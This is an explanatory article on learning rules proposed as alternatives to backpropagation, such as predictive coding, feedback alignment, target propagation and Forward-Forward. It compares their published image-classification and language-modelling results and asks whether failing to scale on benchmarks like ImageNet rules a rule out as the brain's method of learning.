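# Is supervised image classification a fair test of brain-like learning rules?

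## Learning rules, objectives and what "brain-like" means

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. A learning rule is the procedure for changing each weight after experience. Almost every modern network learns by backpropagation, which computes each weight's effect on the network's error by passing error signals backwards from the output towards the input. Many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this, and since the 1980s researchers have proposed other rules that a brain could plausibly carry out. They usually test such a rule by training a network with it to label images, then comparing its accuracy with that of a network trained by backpropagation on the same task.

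Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, ran this comparison for several rules. One was predictive coding, from a theory of how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, processes sensory input. On handwritten digits, a small network using predictive coding labelled 99.12% of unseen images correctly, against 99.59% for the same network using backpropagation. The scores were 56.12% and 73.64% on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and 16.32% and 52.45% with a hundred kinds. The accuracy gap, meaning the difference in test accuracy between a rule and backpropagation on the same network and data, grew from about half a percentage point to 36 points as the task got harder.

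The network's poor score does not clearly show whether the cortex learns by predictive coding. People tell birds from trucks easily, so the score could mean that the cortex does not use predictive coding, or not this version of it. But it could also come from the training data, since nobody learns to see from fifty thousand labelled thumbnails, or from the network itself, which has little in common with a visual cortex.

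### Four ingredients of a score

A network's accuracy depends on four things, and the learning rule is only one of them. The objective is the quantity that learning is meant to improve, such as the number of correct labels. The architecture is how many units the network has, how many layers they form, and which units connect to which. The data are the examples the network learns from. The learning rule determines how each weight changes, given the other three.

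Results from Lv and colleagues suggest how much factors other than the learning rule matter. With backpropagation, accuracy on the ten-category photographs was 58.60% in a multilayer perceptron, where each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and 73.64% in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. Changing the architecture alone therefore raised accuracy by 15 points, a little less than the 17.5-point gap between predictive coding and backpropagation in the convolutional network.

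A learning rule's accuracy can also depend on the network it trains, so results from one network may not hold for another. Forward-Forward, a rule from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, trains each layer to respond strongly to genuine examples and weakly to false ones. It reached 96.99% on digits in the perceptron but only 15.66% in the convolutional network, where guessing would give 10%.

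A learning rule can be hard to separate from its objective. Backpropagation normally trains a network end-to-end, with error signals travelling from the last layer to the first. In a method called local losses, each layer instead has its own small classifier and learns from that classifier's errors, so no error signal crosses from one layer to another. The arithmetic inside each layer is still backpropagation, but the network now has several objectives instead of one. Local losses scored 72.18% on the ten-category photographs, close to ordinary backpropagation, but 35.39% on the hundred-category ones, where ordinary backpropagation reached 52.45%. Whether that 17-point gap is due to the rule or the objective depends partly on how the two are defined.

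### Backpropagation in a small network

A network that classifies handwritten digits might have 784 input units, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, a hidden layer of 100 units, and ten output units, one per digit. Each hidden or output unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed curve that lets the network compute more than weighted sums. The label for a picture of a 7 is one-hot, meaning that the target is 1 for the output unit that stands for 7 and 0 for the other nine.

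After each picture, backpropagation changes the weight from unit i to unit j by

Δw_ij = −η h_i δ_j

Here h_i is the activity of the sending unit, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The error signal δ_j of the receiving unit measures how fast the network's error would rise if the input to unit j rose a little. The minus sign moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. For a hidden unit, the error signal is

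δ_j = f′(a_j) Σ_k δ_k w_jk

where a_j is the summed input to unit j, f′(a_j) is the slope of the activation function at that point, k runs over the units in the next layer, and w_jk is the forward weight from j to k. A hidden unit inherits blame from the units it feeds, in proportion to the weights that connect it to them. Working out these shares is what researchers call credit assignment.

Suppose that for the picture of a 7 the network outputs 0.6 for the digit 1 and 0.3 for the digit 7. With the usual objective for classification, an output unit's error signal is its output minus its target, so it is 0.6 for the 1 and −0.7 for the 7. A hidden unit has a weight of 0.5 to the 1, −0.2 to the 7 and zero to the rest. Its sum is 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.7) × (−0.2) = 0.44. If the slope is 1, that is its error signal, and since it is positive the hidden unit was too active. For a pixel with activity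 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from that pixel to the hidden unit falls by about 0.035. (Some authors define the error as target minus output and drop the minus sign from the update, which comes to the same thing.)

One backward sweep gives the changes for all 79,400 weights in this network. Nudging each weight in turn and measuring the error would take a separate trial for each weight. *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019) states that the work in backpropagation grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the work in classic numerical methods grows with the square of that number.

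### Why neuroscientists doubt that brains do this

Francis Crick, who turned to neuroscience after helping discover the structure of DNA, was an early sceptic. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) wrote that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021) quotes him as saying in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation".

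One reason is that the feedback weights must mirror the forward weights. Calculating 0.44 required 0.5 and −0.2, the strengths of the hidden unit's forward connections. Synapses generally carry signals one way, so in a brain the error would have to come back along a different connection with exactly the same strength. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) notes that two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would produce, but some pairs of connected neurons lack them. Where they do exist, the two directions do not match precisely in strength or even in sign, according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025).

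The error signal of 0.44 must also reach the hidden unit without changing its activity, because the update for the next layer's weights uses the activity from the forward pass. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, count this among the serious objections, because it does not fit the known ways feedback works between neurons. Crick had raised the related point that errors would have to travel rapidly back along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output away from it. Real neurons also communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, for which the slope f′ has no clear meaning. Backpropagation needs a separate backward phase, and the forward activities must be stored until then.

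These objections apply to backpropagation as engineers write it, but less strongly to something close to it. Whittington and Bogacz review several models that approximate its updates even though each synapse changes only according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, goes further and argues that the cortex does approximate backpropagation, by representing an error as a change over time. In this account, neurons first settle into a prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, into a state that reflects what actually happened. The difference between the two states is the error signal, so the brain doesn't need a separate channel to carry it.

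Some direct evidence supports the synaptic part of this. In a laboratory experiment that O'Reilly cites, researchers drove pairs of connected neurons at one rate for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or a different rate for another 100. Connections strengthened when the rate rose from 25 to 50 hertz and weakened when it fell from 50 to 25. When the rate stayed constant, even at the higher rate, they showed no net change. This counts against the view that synapses respond simply to how active the two neurons are. It does not establish that the cortex assigns credit correctly through many layers, which is what matters for hard tasks.

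### Four families of alternatives

Most of the alternatives aim to be local rules, which use only signals available at or near the connection they change. Authors differ on whether "near" means the synapse itself, the layer, or a block of several layers. A rule that is local to the layer may still require more than any single synapse could supply.

Hebbian learning is based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. In the simplest version, the change in a weight is the product of the learning rate and the activities of the sending and receiving units, usually with a decay term that stops weights from growing without limit. The rule is local to the synapse and uses no error signal. In the digit network, the connection between a dark pixel and an active hidden unit would strengthen whether the answer was right or wrong.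 Lv and colleagues therefore train the last, classifying layer of their Hebbian networks separately, using gradients.

Feedback alignment still sends errors backward, but through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. If the random weights in the example were 0.1 and 0.9, the hidden unit would receive 0.06 − 0.63 = −0.57, a signal with the wrong sign. Networks still learn, at least on simple problems, because the forward weights gradually align with the random ones until the error signals point in roughly the right direction. The rule removes weight transport, but the errors still start at the output layer and require a separate channel. Later variants also train the feedback weights. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, report that some of these variants come within about one percentage point of backpropagation on ImageNet, the hardest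 of the common image datasets.

In target propagation, each layer receives a target for its activity instead of an error. A second set of connections learns to run the network in reverse, reconstructing the hidden layer's activity from the output. Feeding the correct label into these connections gives an estimate of the activity the hidden units should have had, and the units' incoming weights then change to bring their activity closer to that estimate. The error that guides each change is local to the layer. The method depends heavily on how well the reverse connections reconstruct activity, and a common variant, difference target propagation, adds a correction for their mistakes.

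In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of its neighbour, and separate error units carry the difference between the prediction and the activity. During training, the experimenter fixes the image at one end of the network and the label at the other, and the activities in between adjust until the total squared prediction error stops falling. The weights change only after the activities settle. Each weight's update depends on the activity and error at its two ends, so it is local to the synapse. Under certain assumptions, the updates match those of backpropagation. Settling is slow, though, because it takes many rounds per image, and a brain would have to finish before the scene changed.

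### What "brain-like" covers

No agreed test decides whether a rule is biologically plausible. Lv and colleagues propose five criteria: forward and feedback weights need not match, errors are local, training needs no separate phases, the rule can work with spiking neurons, and error signals carry no plus or minus sign. By their count, Hebbian learning meets all five, while feedback alignment and target propagation each meet two. They do not count predictive coding as meeting the first criterion, because the version they describe reuses the forward weights for feedback, but another survey, by Al Mubasher and Awad, lists it among the rules that avoid weight transport (copying the forward weights into the feedback path).

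All five criteria concern the mechanism of learning. They don't require the objective or the data to resemble anything an animal encounters, so a rule could meet all five while learning from labels that no animal receives. They also don't require the rule to learn anything difficult. Bartunov and colleagues later added that requirement under the name of behavioural realism, which means that a model of brain learning should be able to learn the hard tasks that people learn.

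### Labels, probes and datasets

The standard test uses supervised learning, in which every example is labelled with the correct answer. In self-supervised learning, the examples are unlabelled and the objective comes from the data themselves. A network might predict a hidden part of an image from the rest, or learn to give similar responses to two crops of the same photograph. The choice between these objectives does not determine the learning rule, because backpropagation and many local rules can train a network either way.

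A self-supervised network has no output units for "7" or "bird", so researchers usually score it with a linear probe. They freeze the network, feed it labelled images, and train a simple classifier that uses only weighted sums of the network's activities, or features. If the probe does well, the features already separate the categories. Even an untrained network with random weights supports some classification, so a probe's score is most informative when compared with the score for such a network.

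Three datasets dominate the tests, together with CIFAR-100, the hundred-category companion to CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Contents | Categories | Image size in pixels | Number of images | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 10% |
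| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs | 100 | 32 × 32 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 1% |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects in natural scenes | 1,000 | Usually resized to 224 × 224 | About 1.28 million training, 50,000 validation | 0.1% |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten categories and images of nearly the same size, but they pose different problems. As Bartunov and colleagues point out, 7s look enough alike that there is a typical one, and a network can classify many digits correctly by matching images against a template. Birds vary too much in pose, colour and background for any one to be typical, so a network needs several layers of features to group them. ImageNet is harder still, with a hundred times as many categories and about 150,000 input values per image, compared with 784 in MNIST. The rules that Bartunov and colleagues tried in 2018 did very badly on ImageNet.

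## How the supervised test is run and what it has found

To measure an accuracy gap, researchers choose a network, train one copy with backpropagation and another with the candidate rule, tune the settings of each, and compare the two on images that neither has seen. Each step can reasonably be done in more than one way, and these choices can widen the gap or even reverse it, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows which choices were made.

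### Choices that favour one side

The depth of the network alone can decide which rule wins. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, trained about twenty rules on CIFAR-10 in convolutional networks of three, six and nine layers, with a shared budget of 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Some of their results, in per cent correct:

| Learning rule | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
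|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 79.26 | 85.30 | 86.12 |
| Local losses (classifier and similarity objective in each layer) | 82.82 | 82.51 | 82.75 |
| Predictive coding, 20 settling rounds | 79.03 | 83.67 | 83.01 |
| Predictive coding, 1 settling round | 66.24 | 59.72 | 52.35 |
| Difference target propagation | 75.54 | 66.84 | 56.94 |
| Forward-Forward | 47.98 | 52.31 | 54.05 |

Local losses beat backpropagation by 3.6 points in a three-layer network but fall 3.4 points behind it in a nine-layer one. Difference target propagation trails backpropagation by 4 points in the shallow network and by 29 in the deep one, because backpropagation improves with the extra layers while target propagation gets worse.

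*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) compared end-to-end training with a scheme in which each layer learns without any information from the layers above it. In identical networks learning from unlabelled images, the gap between the two shrank as the layers became wider. Without such a restriction on learning, the best architectures tend to be deep rather than wide, so a researcher who borrows a standard network has usually picked one that suits backpropagation.

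The backpropagation baseline can make a new learning rule look better or worse than it is. Backpropagation reached 86% in the nine-layer network above, but Wu and colleagues got 95% on the same dataset with an 18-layer residual network, which has shortcuts that let signals skip layers. They used a standard training recipe that includes randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Any rival looks better against a weak baseline, but a strong one can put a new rule at a disadvantage, because engineers have spent many years refining the settings for backpropagation and have not done the same for the new rule.

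An experimenter who trains a network with the candidate rule must decide how much backpropagation to leave in. The first implementation of difference target propagation still used backpropagation to set the target for the last hidden layer. For rules that settle, the experimenter must also choose how much settling time to allow, which can greatly affect the score. In the nine-layer network, predictive coding scored 52% with one settling round per update and 83% with twenty.

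Equal tuning effort does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Target propagation trains forward and reverse connections together, so it has at least twice as many settings to tune, and the same number of trials tests a smaller share of the possible combinations. Using one optimiser (the method that turns error signals into step sizes) for every rule also biases the comparison. Wu and colleagues point out that plain gradient descent suits residual networks but handicaps local rules, which researchers usually train with an adaptive method called Adam, and that imposing Adam would handicap backpropagation.

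In their experiments on residual networks, they therefore trained each rule with the default settings from its own literature. They then tried a tougher recipe that distorted the training images more heavily and did more to prevent memorisation. In a 108-layer network, backpropagation's lead over the best local rule fell from 11.1 to 7.8 points on CIFAR-100, but rose from 8.2 to 11.3 on Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet with 200 categories. Each figure comes from a single run, and the tougher recipe also used larger images for Tiny ImageNet. Even so, the gap shifted by about three points on each dataset when the recipe changed, which is a reason not to read much into small gaps.

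The training set-up can greatly affect a learning rule's score. Forward-Forward scored 47.98% in the three-layer network in the table, but 73.73% elsewhere in the same work, in a three-layer network with the same layer widths but a different training set-up.

The last step, comparing test error, depends on when training stops and how the experimenter reads out the answer. A fixed number of epochs favours rules that learn fast. The readout matters for a rule such as Forward-Forward, whose layers have no output units for the categories. In the original method, the experimenter attaches each possible label to a copy of the image, runs all the copies through the network, and picks the label that produces the most activity. The alternative, a linear probe, tests the network's features but not the rule's own ability to classify images.

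### The founding test

Bartunov and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to try biologically motivated learning rules on ImageNet. They compared backpropagation with feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation, including their own simplified version, which no longer used backpropagation to set any layer's target.

Parts of the design favoured the brain-like rules. The researchers searched by hand for architectures that suited difference target propagation, then used the same architectures for the other rules. They also used the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function, which had worked better with target propagation than the usual alternative. They searched separately for each rule's learning rate and similar settings. They trained for up to 500 epochs and took the lowest error in that time as the result.

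Bartunov and colleagues used locally connected layers in their main networks. Each unit in these layers takes input from a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights. A convolutional network shares weights across the image, which a brain could do only if many neurons had exactly the same weights, and no evidence suggests that they do. Locally connected layers are closer to a visual cortex, but they use so much memory that the ImageNet network had to have fewer filters.

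They reported errors, which convert to these accuracies (in per cent, taking the better version of each kind of target propagation):

| Dataset and network | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Difference target propagation | Simplified version | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, locally connected | 98.83 | 98.74 | 98.54 | 98.10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 58.68 | 58.03 | 57.68 | 45.73 | 10 |
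| CIFAR-10, locally connected | 67.59 | 62.56 | 60.53 | 54.34 | 10 |
| ImageNet, locally connected | 28.57 | 6.92 | 1.66 | 0.72 | 0.1 |

On MNIST, the rules perform almost equally well. On CIFAR-10, the results depend on the network's architecture. In a fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron), feedback alignment and difference target propagation scored within a point of backpropagation. Switching to local connections improved all three but widened the gap, because backpropagation gained 8.9 points while feedback alignment gained 4.5 and difference target propagation 2.9.

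The training errors help to explain why. In the locally connected network, backpropagation mislabelled under 1% of the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on, feedback alignment 17% and difference target propagation about 29%. The alternatives therefore had trouble learning the training images as well as generalising to new ones.

On ImageNet, the top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong) was 71.43% for backpropagation, 93.08% for feedback alignment and 98.34% at best for difference target propagation. Feedback alignment was right about 70 times as often as chance, and difference target propagation about 17 times as often. Both rules learned something, but far too little to recognise objects. Direct feedback alignment, a variant that sends errors straight from the output to every layer, has no ImageNet score because it needed more memory than a 16-gigabyte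 graphics processor has.

Even the matched baseline, a locally connected network trained by backpropagation, got seven in ten images wrong. A convolutional network trained by backpropagation classified 36.07% of images correctly, while a 50-layer residual network of the time could reach about 76%. The 22-point gap between backpropagation and feedback alignment is therefore a poor guide to the gap in a network that works well.

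Limited training time is another weakness of the test. Reviewers of the paper by Bartunov and colleagues noticed that on CIFAR-10 the test error of some rules still seemed to be falling at epoch 500. One reviewer accepted a fixed training budget as a good measure for engineering but doubted that it suited models of the brain, because a network with random starting weights lacks the biases that evolution supplies. The ImageNet runs gave an even greater advantage to rules that learn quickly at first, because the researchers tried 60 random combinations of settings for each rule and could continue only the best after ten epochs.

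Bartunov and colleagues offered three interpretations of the failure. The existing rules might need changes, additions or better tuning before they could account for learning in the brain. Researchers might need to find new rules that fit physiology and also scale. Or people might do well at such tasks because of other adaptive capacities that the networks lacked. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it varied the rule while leaving out everything else that a brain might use for the task.

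They also warned that it would be "premature to conclude" that target propagation cannot do well on ImageNet. Deeper networks may need more careful tuning, such as a separate learning rate or noise level for each layer, and standard convolutional network designs were developed around backpropagation. They concluded firmly only that applying these rules as they stood did not solve real problems, even in moderately large networks. The data support this conclusion, and later work soon showed that the warning was sensible.

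### Failures that small changes reversed

Within months, *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported that a rule closely related to feedback alignment worked on ImageNet. Under this rule, called sign-symmetry, each feedback weight has the same sign as the matching forward weight but a fixed size. The hidden unit in the earlier digit example has forward weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and a true error signal of 0.44. If every feedback weight has size 0.3, the unit receives 0.6 × 0.3 + (−0.7) × (−0.3) = 0.39, which is close to the true signal.

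In an 18-layer residual network, feedback alignment scored 9.48%, sign-symmetry 62.09% and backpropagation 66.86%. The architecture was the same for all three, so the jump from 9% to 62% came from the change to the rule. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, sign-symmetry scored slightly higher than backpropagation, at 52.43% against 50.85%. However, sign-symmetry requires the feedback pathway to have the sign of every forward weight, which is a weaker form of the weight transport problem.

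Target propagation had a similar recovery. *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets* (2022) changed what the reverse connections learn. Instead of learning to reconstruct activity, they learn to satisfy

∂G = (∂F)ᵀ

where F is the forward step from one layer to the next, G is the reverse step, and ∂ stands for the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a layer that only computes weighted sums, this means that the reverse weights equal the forward ones. The network reaches that state without copying any weights, by adding small amounts of noise to its activity and adjusting the reverse connections according to what comes back. When the condition holds, and the targets differ only slightly from the actual activity, target propagation makes the same weight changes as backpropagation.

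With this change, difference target propagation scored 89.38% on CIFAR-10, against 89.07% for backpropagation in the same network. In a single run on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, it scored 36.81% against backpropagation's 37.47%. These were convolutional networks with shared weights, which Bartunov and colleagues had ruled out as unrealistic, so the result does not repeat their test under the same conditions. But it shows that the collapse of 2018 was not inherent to target propagation. In both recoveries, the rule improved because its feedback became more like backpropagation's.

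### Supervised results in 2026

That pattern holds across the field. In August 2026 Al Mubasher and Awad collected the largest result they could find for each family of rules. The table below gives the main entries as accuracies, including two families not yet described, equilibrium propagation and dendritic localized learning. In equilibrium propagation, a network settles twice, once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer, and each weight changes according to the difference. Dendritic localized learning is modelled on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its input.

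| Family | Largest result | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror (feedback weights learn to match forward ones) | 76.6% on ImageNet, 50-layer residual network | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment | 69.30% on ImageNet, 18-layer residual network | 69.69% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 88.3% on CIFAR-10; later work used ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | About 0.6 points higher on CIFAR-10 |
| Predictive coding | Networks of about 15 layers on Tiny ImageNet | Slightly higher |
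| Dendritic localized learning | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and small subsets of ImageNet | Similar |
| Forward-Forward | 26.21% on ImageNet | 76.21%, 50-layer residual network |

The rules that match backpropagation on full-size ImageNet all send an error signal back through the network. Al Mubasher and Awad call a rule strictly local if it sends no such signal, whether exact, random or approximate. They say they would change their minds about scaling if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet, or in a GPT-class language model, with comparable computing power. They found no such case.

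Two entries in their collection need qualifying. For target propagation, they cite only the 2018 failure and leave out the near-parity with backpropagation on shrunken ImageNet images. For Forward-Forward, the backpropagation figure comes from a separate work with its own training recipe, so the 50-point difference is not between matched networks. The low Forward-Forward score itself looks solid, because a different variant scored almost the same. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) reports 25.70% on ImageNet, although the same method came within a point of its backpropagation baseline on CIFAR-100. Near-parity on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories of tiny photographs, evidently does not predict the result on ImageNet, where the photographs are larger and there are a thousand categories.

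One recent result seems to show a local rule beating backpropagation outright. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, built networks that respect two facts about real neurons: a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and it either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. They replaced each hidden unit with a pair, one active when the underlying quantity is positive and the other when it is negative. Feedback also travels in pairs. For a connection from unit j to unit i, the update is

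Δw_ij = η x_j (p_i − n_i)

where x_j is the sending unit's activity, and p_i and n_i are the activities of two feedback populations, one calling for a stronger connection and the other for a weaker one. On Tiny ImageNet this network scored 42.31%. An ordinary convolutional network trained by backpropagation scored 35.58%, or 37.10% with twice as many channels.

The advantage probably comes from the architecture. Abel and Ullman prove that when the forward and feedback weights match, their rule makes exactly the same changes as backpropagation. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the two methods performed almost equally on the paired network, with the local rule scoring 56.48% and backpropagation 56.43%. An ordinary network trained by backpropagation scored 54.06%. The rule also depends on the two pathways starting out nearly aligned, and accuracy fell to 41.71% when they started far apart. The Tiny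 ImageNet baselines were modest too, with Wu and colleagues' residual networks reaching between 56% and 67% when trained with backpropagation.

### Why Forward-Forward falls behind

Forward-Forward is a useful case because it takes locality to an extreme, with each layer learning alone. For a genuine example x⁺, such as an image with its correct label attached, and a false example x⁻, with a wrong label, a layer tries to minimise

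−log σ(G(x⁺) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(x⁻))

Here G, called goodness, is usually the sum of the layer's squared activities, θ is a threshold, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when goodness is well above the threshold for genuine examples and well below it for false ones.

Wu and colleagues trace the rule's poor results to two causes. Each layer's input keeps shifting because the layers below it are learning at the same time, and those lower layers do not change in ways that help it. They prove that the average loss falls quickly towards a region around the minimum, but cannot guarantee that it gets any closer. The proof applies only near the starting weights and gives an upper limit on the remaining error, so it does not show that any error must remain. A small simulated network did show the predicted plateau.

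The other cause is that, as depth increases, a layer's responses to different images become more alike, until the signals that guide learning all point in nearly the same direction. Backpropagation counteracts this by sending errors from the output back to the middle layers. If two images produce the same response in a middle layer but need different labels, their errors differ, which pushes the layer's responses apart.

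Wu and colleagues tested the effect of locality directly by dividing a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks and letting gradients flow within each block but not between blocks. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 53.0% with twelve one-layer blocks, 67.6% with four three-layer blocks, and 78.7% with a single twelve-layer block. Ordinary backpropagation with the usual classification objective scored 85.7%. Letting gradients cross layers therefore closed about 26 of the 33 points between Forward-Forward and backpropagation, and the other 7 reflect the objective and other differences. This split is rough because changing the number of blocks also changed the number of separate objectives and optimisers.

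Local learning rules come much closer to backpropagation's accuracy when each layer has a better objective. In residual networks on CIFAR-10, Forward-Forward and its close variants scored between 29% and 42%, while the best rules that gave each block its own supervised objective stayed within about 6 points of backpropagation's 95%. Adding layers did not hurt those rules. On CIFAR-100, the gap between backpropagation and the best of them narrowed from 13.1 points in an 18-layer network to 11.1 in a 108-layer one. The gap grew on harder datasets, from nothing on MNIST to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 or more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the deepest network.

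The clearest trend with model size was in language modelling. Wu and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next piece of text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. As the models grew from 7 million to 124 million parameters, and the training text grew with them, perplexity fell from 138 to 28 with backpropagation and from 516 to 258 with Forward-Forward. Forward-Forward's perplexity therefore went from 3.7 to 9.2 times that of backpropagation. With a separate classifier in each layer, the ratio to backpropagation rose only from 1.2 to 1.5, but it increased with every increase in size.

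## The case that failing to scale rules a learning rule out

Some researchers would drop a learning rule as an account of the brain if it falls far behind on hard tasks, however well it fits the biology of synapses. Their argument has five steps:

1. People learn hard tasks that evolution did not prepare them for.
2. The brain therefore has a powerful, general-purpose learning rule.
3. A rule that cannot learn hard tasks is therefore not the brain's rule.
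4. Classifying ImageNet photographs is a hard task of this kind.
5. A rule that cannot learn ImageNet is therefore not the brain's rule.

### Three versions of the argument

Bartunov and colleagues made this case in reply to a possible objection to their own experiment. Poor results on machine-learning datasets might be a "red herring", they wrote, because the networks lack much of what helps a brain adapt, including several kinds of plasticity and the biases that evolution supplies. They answered that a model of learning needs behavioural realism, meaning the ability to learn the hard tasks that people learn, as well as a good fit with biology. People master complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, so the brain appears to have a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm. If a weak rule is holding a model back, adding other adaptive mechanisms is unlikely to reveal much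 about the brain.

Their conclusion is milder than step 5. They wanted performance on difficult tasks to become one measure of biological realism, and did not say that a bad result is enough to rule out a learning rule.

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020), most of whom had also worked on that study, made a similar case in *Backpropagation and the Brain*, citing skills such as playing the board game Go, programming and surgery. These examples are well chosen because people have been programming computers, for instance, for only a few generations, too short a time for natural selection to have adapted anyone to it.

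O'Reilly goes further and makes scaling the first of three criteria for a sufficient account of how the cortex learns. The account must approximate a powerful, general-purpose algorithm that is known to scale to human-level intelligence. Known circuits in the cortex and connected structures must be able to carry out the algorithm, and each part must be explained in detail at the chemical level. O'Reilly considers the first criterion the most restrictive and says only error backpropagation meets it, since backpropagation trains large language models and practically every other powerful network. In O'Reilly's view, Hebbian learning fails this criterion because it only picks up which neurons tend to be active together, and there is no reason to believe this can train a network with many layers.

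Requiring a rule to be "known to scale" excludes any rule that nobody has yet made to work, and the brain's rule could be one of those. O'Reilly allows that someone might find a more powerful algorithm than backpropagation but thinks this increasingly unlikely after so much research. However, engineers have mostly searched for rules that run well on digital chips, so their failure to find a rival is weaker evidence about what neurons can do.

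The criterion is lenient in that a theory can meet it by approximating backpropagation, without a competitive score of its own. O'Reilly's model, which approximates backpropagation, has learned a range of cognitive tasks in simulated spiking networks, but the evidence of scaling comes from backpropagation itself. Feedback alignment also approximates backpropagation's error signals, and it failed badly on ImageNet in 2018. A theory that relies on such an approximation therefore still has to show that the approximation is close enough to scale.

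### How well the premises hold up

People learn some tasks that are new to the species, but the component skills may be old. A surgeon relies on hand control and depth perception that primates had long before surgery existed, and a Go player relies on the ability to recognize spatial patterns. The more a skill draws on such abilities, the less the learning rule has to supply. But combining them into a new skill, such as reading code, still requires learning.

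It is less clear that a single rule is responsible. O'Reilly describes a second, faster kind of learning in the hippocampus, which stores memories of events, and in the output neurons of the cortex. Strong input to a neuron's outermost branches opens a window of several seconds in which its other synapses can change quickly. On this account, slow error-driven learning builds useful features and the fast mechanism learns to read them out. If the brain combines rules in this way, each might fail a hard task by itself, and researchers who tested them one at a time could wrongly reject them all. The first premise supports the claim that the brain's learning mechanisms are powerful when they work together.

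Step 3 depends on what "cannot" means. If a rule could never learn a hard task in any brain-sized network with a lifetime of experience, then the brain does not learn that task by this rule alone. An experiment shows only that the rule did not learn the task in one network with one amount of training. To conclude that the rule could never learn it, a researcher needs to know why the rule failed.

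ImageNet is an awkward choice for an argument that starts from Go and programming. Animals have recognised objects by sight for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution is most likely to have prepared people for tasks like this one. Bartunov and colleagues note that humans do well on ImageNet, but evolution may explain that success as much as learning does.

A better defence treats ImageNet as a stand-in for any task that requires credit assignment through many layers. If a rule fails on ImageNet because it assigns credit badly, it should fail on other such tasks too. Wu and colleagues found support for this in language modelling, a task without photographs or human labels, where Forward-Forward fell further behind backpropagation as the models grew.

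### Learning by random perturbation

One can calculate why weight perturbation, a simple learning rule, scales badly. The network changes all its weights slightly at random and measures whether its error rises or falls. If the error falls, the weights move further in the same direction, and if it rises, they move the opposite way. Each synapse needs only its own perturbation and a single number broadcast to the whole network, which a chemical such as dopamine might carry. The rule therefore needs no backward pathway and avoids the weight transport problem.

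Let g be the true gradient, a list of N numbers that give how fast the error rises as each weight rises. Let v be a list of N independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ be a small number that sets the size of the perturbation σv. The error changes by about σ(g·v), where g·v means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Dividing by σ and multiplying by v gives an estimate of the gradient:

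ĝ = (g·v) v

This estimate is correct on average. Its entry for weight i is v_i times the sum of g_j v_j over all weights j. The terms for other weights average to zero because the perturbations are independent, which leaves g_i.

Any single estimate, however, points along v or directly against it, and v is a random direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In N dimensions, the squared cosines between any direction and N perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each of them averages 1/N. If one of the axes lies along g, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

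cos ≈ 1/√N

Averaging the estimates from k trials helps, because the parts that lie along g add up while the parts at right angles to it mostly cancel. Suppose that g has length 1. Each estimate then contributes 1 along g, on average, plus a random sideways part of length about √N. After averaging, the sideways part has length about √(N/k). Dividing the part along g by the total length gives

cos ≈ 1/√(1 + N/k) = √(k/(k + N))

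Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, derive almost the same formula for noise added to the activity of units. For two sizes of network it gives these cosines:

| Trials averaged | 1,000 weights | 1,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9995 | 0.71 |

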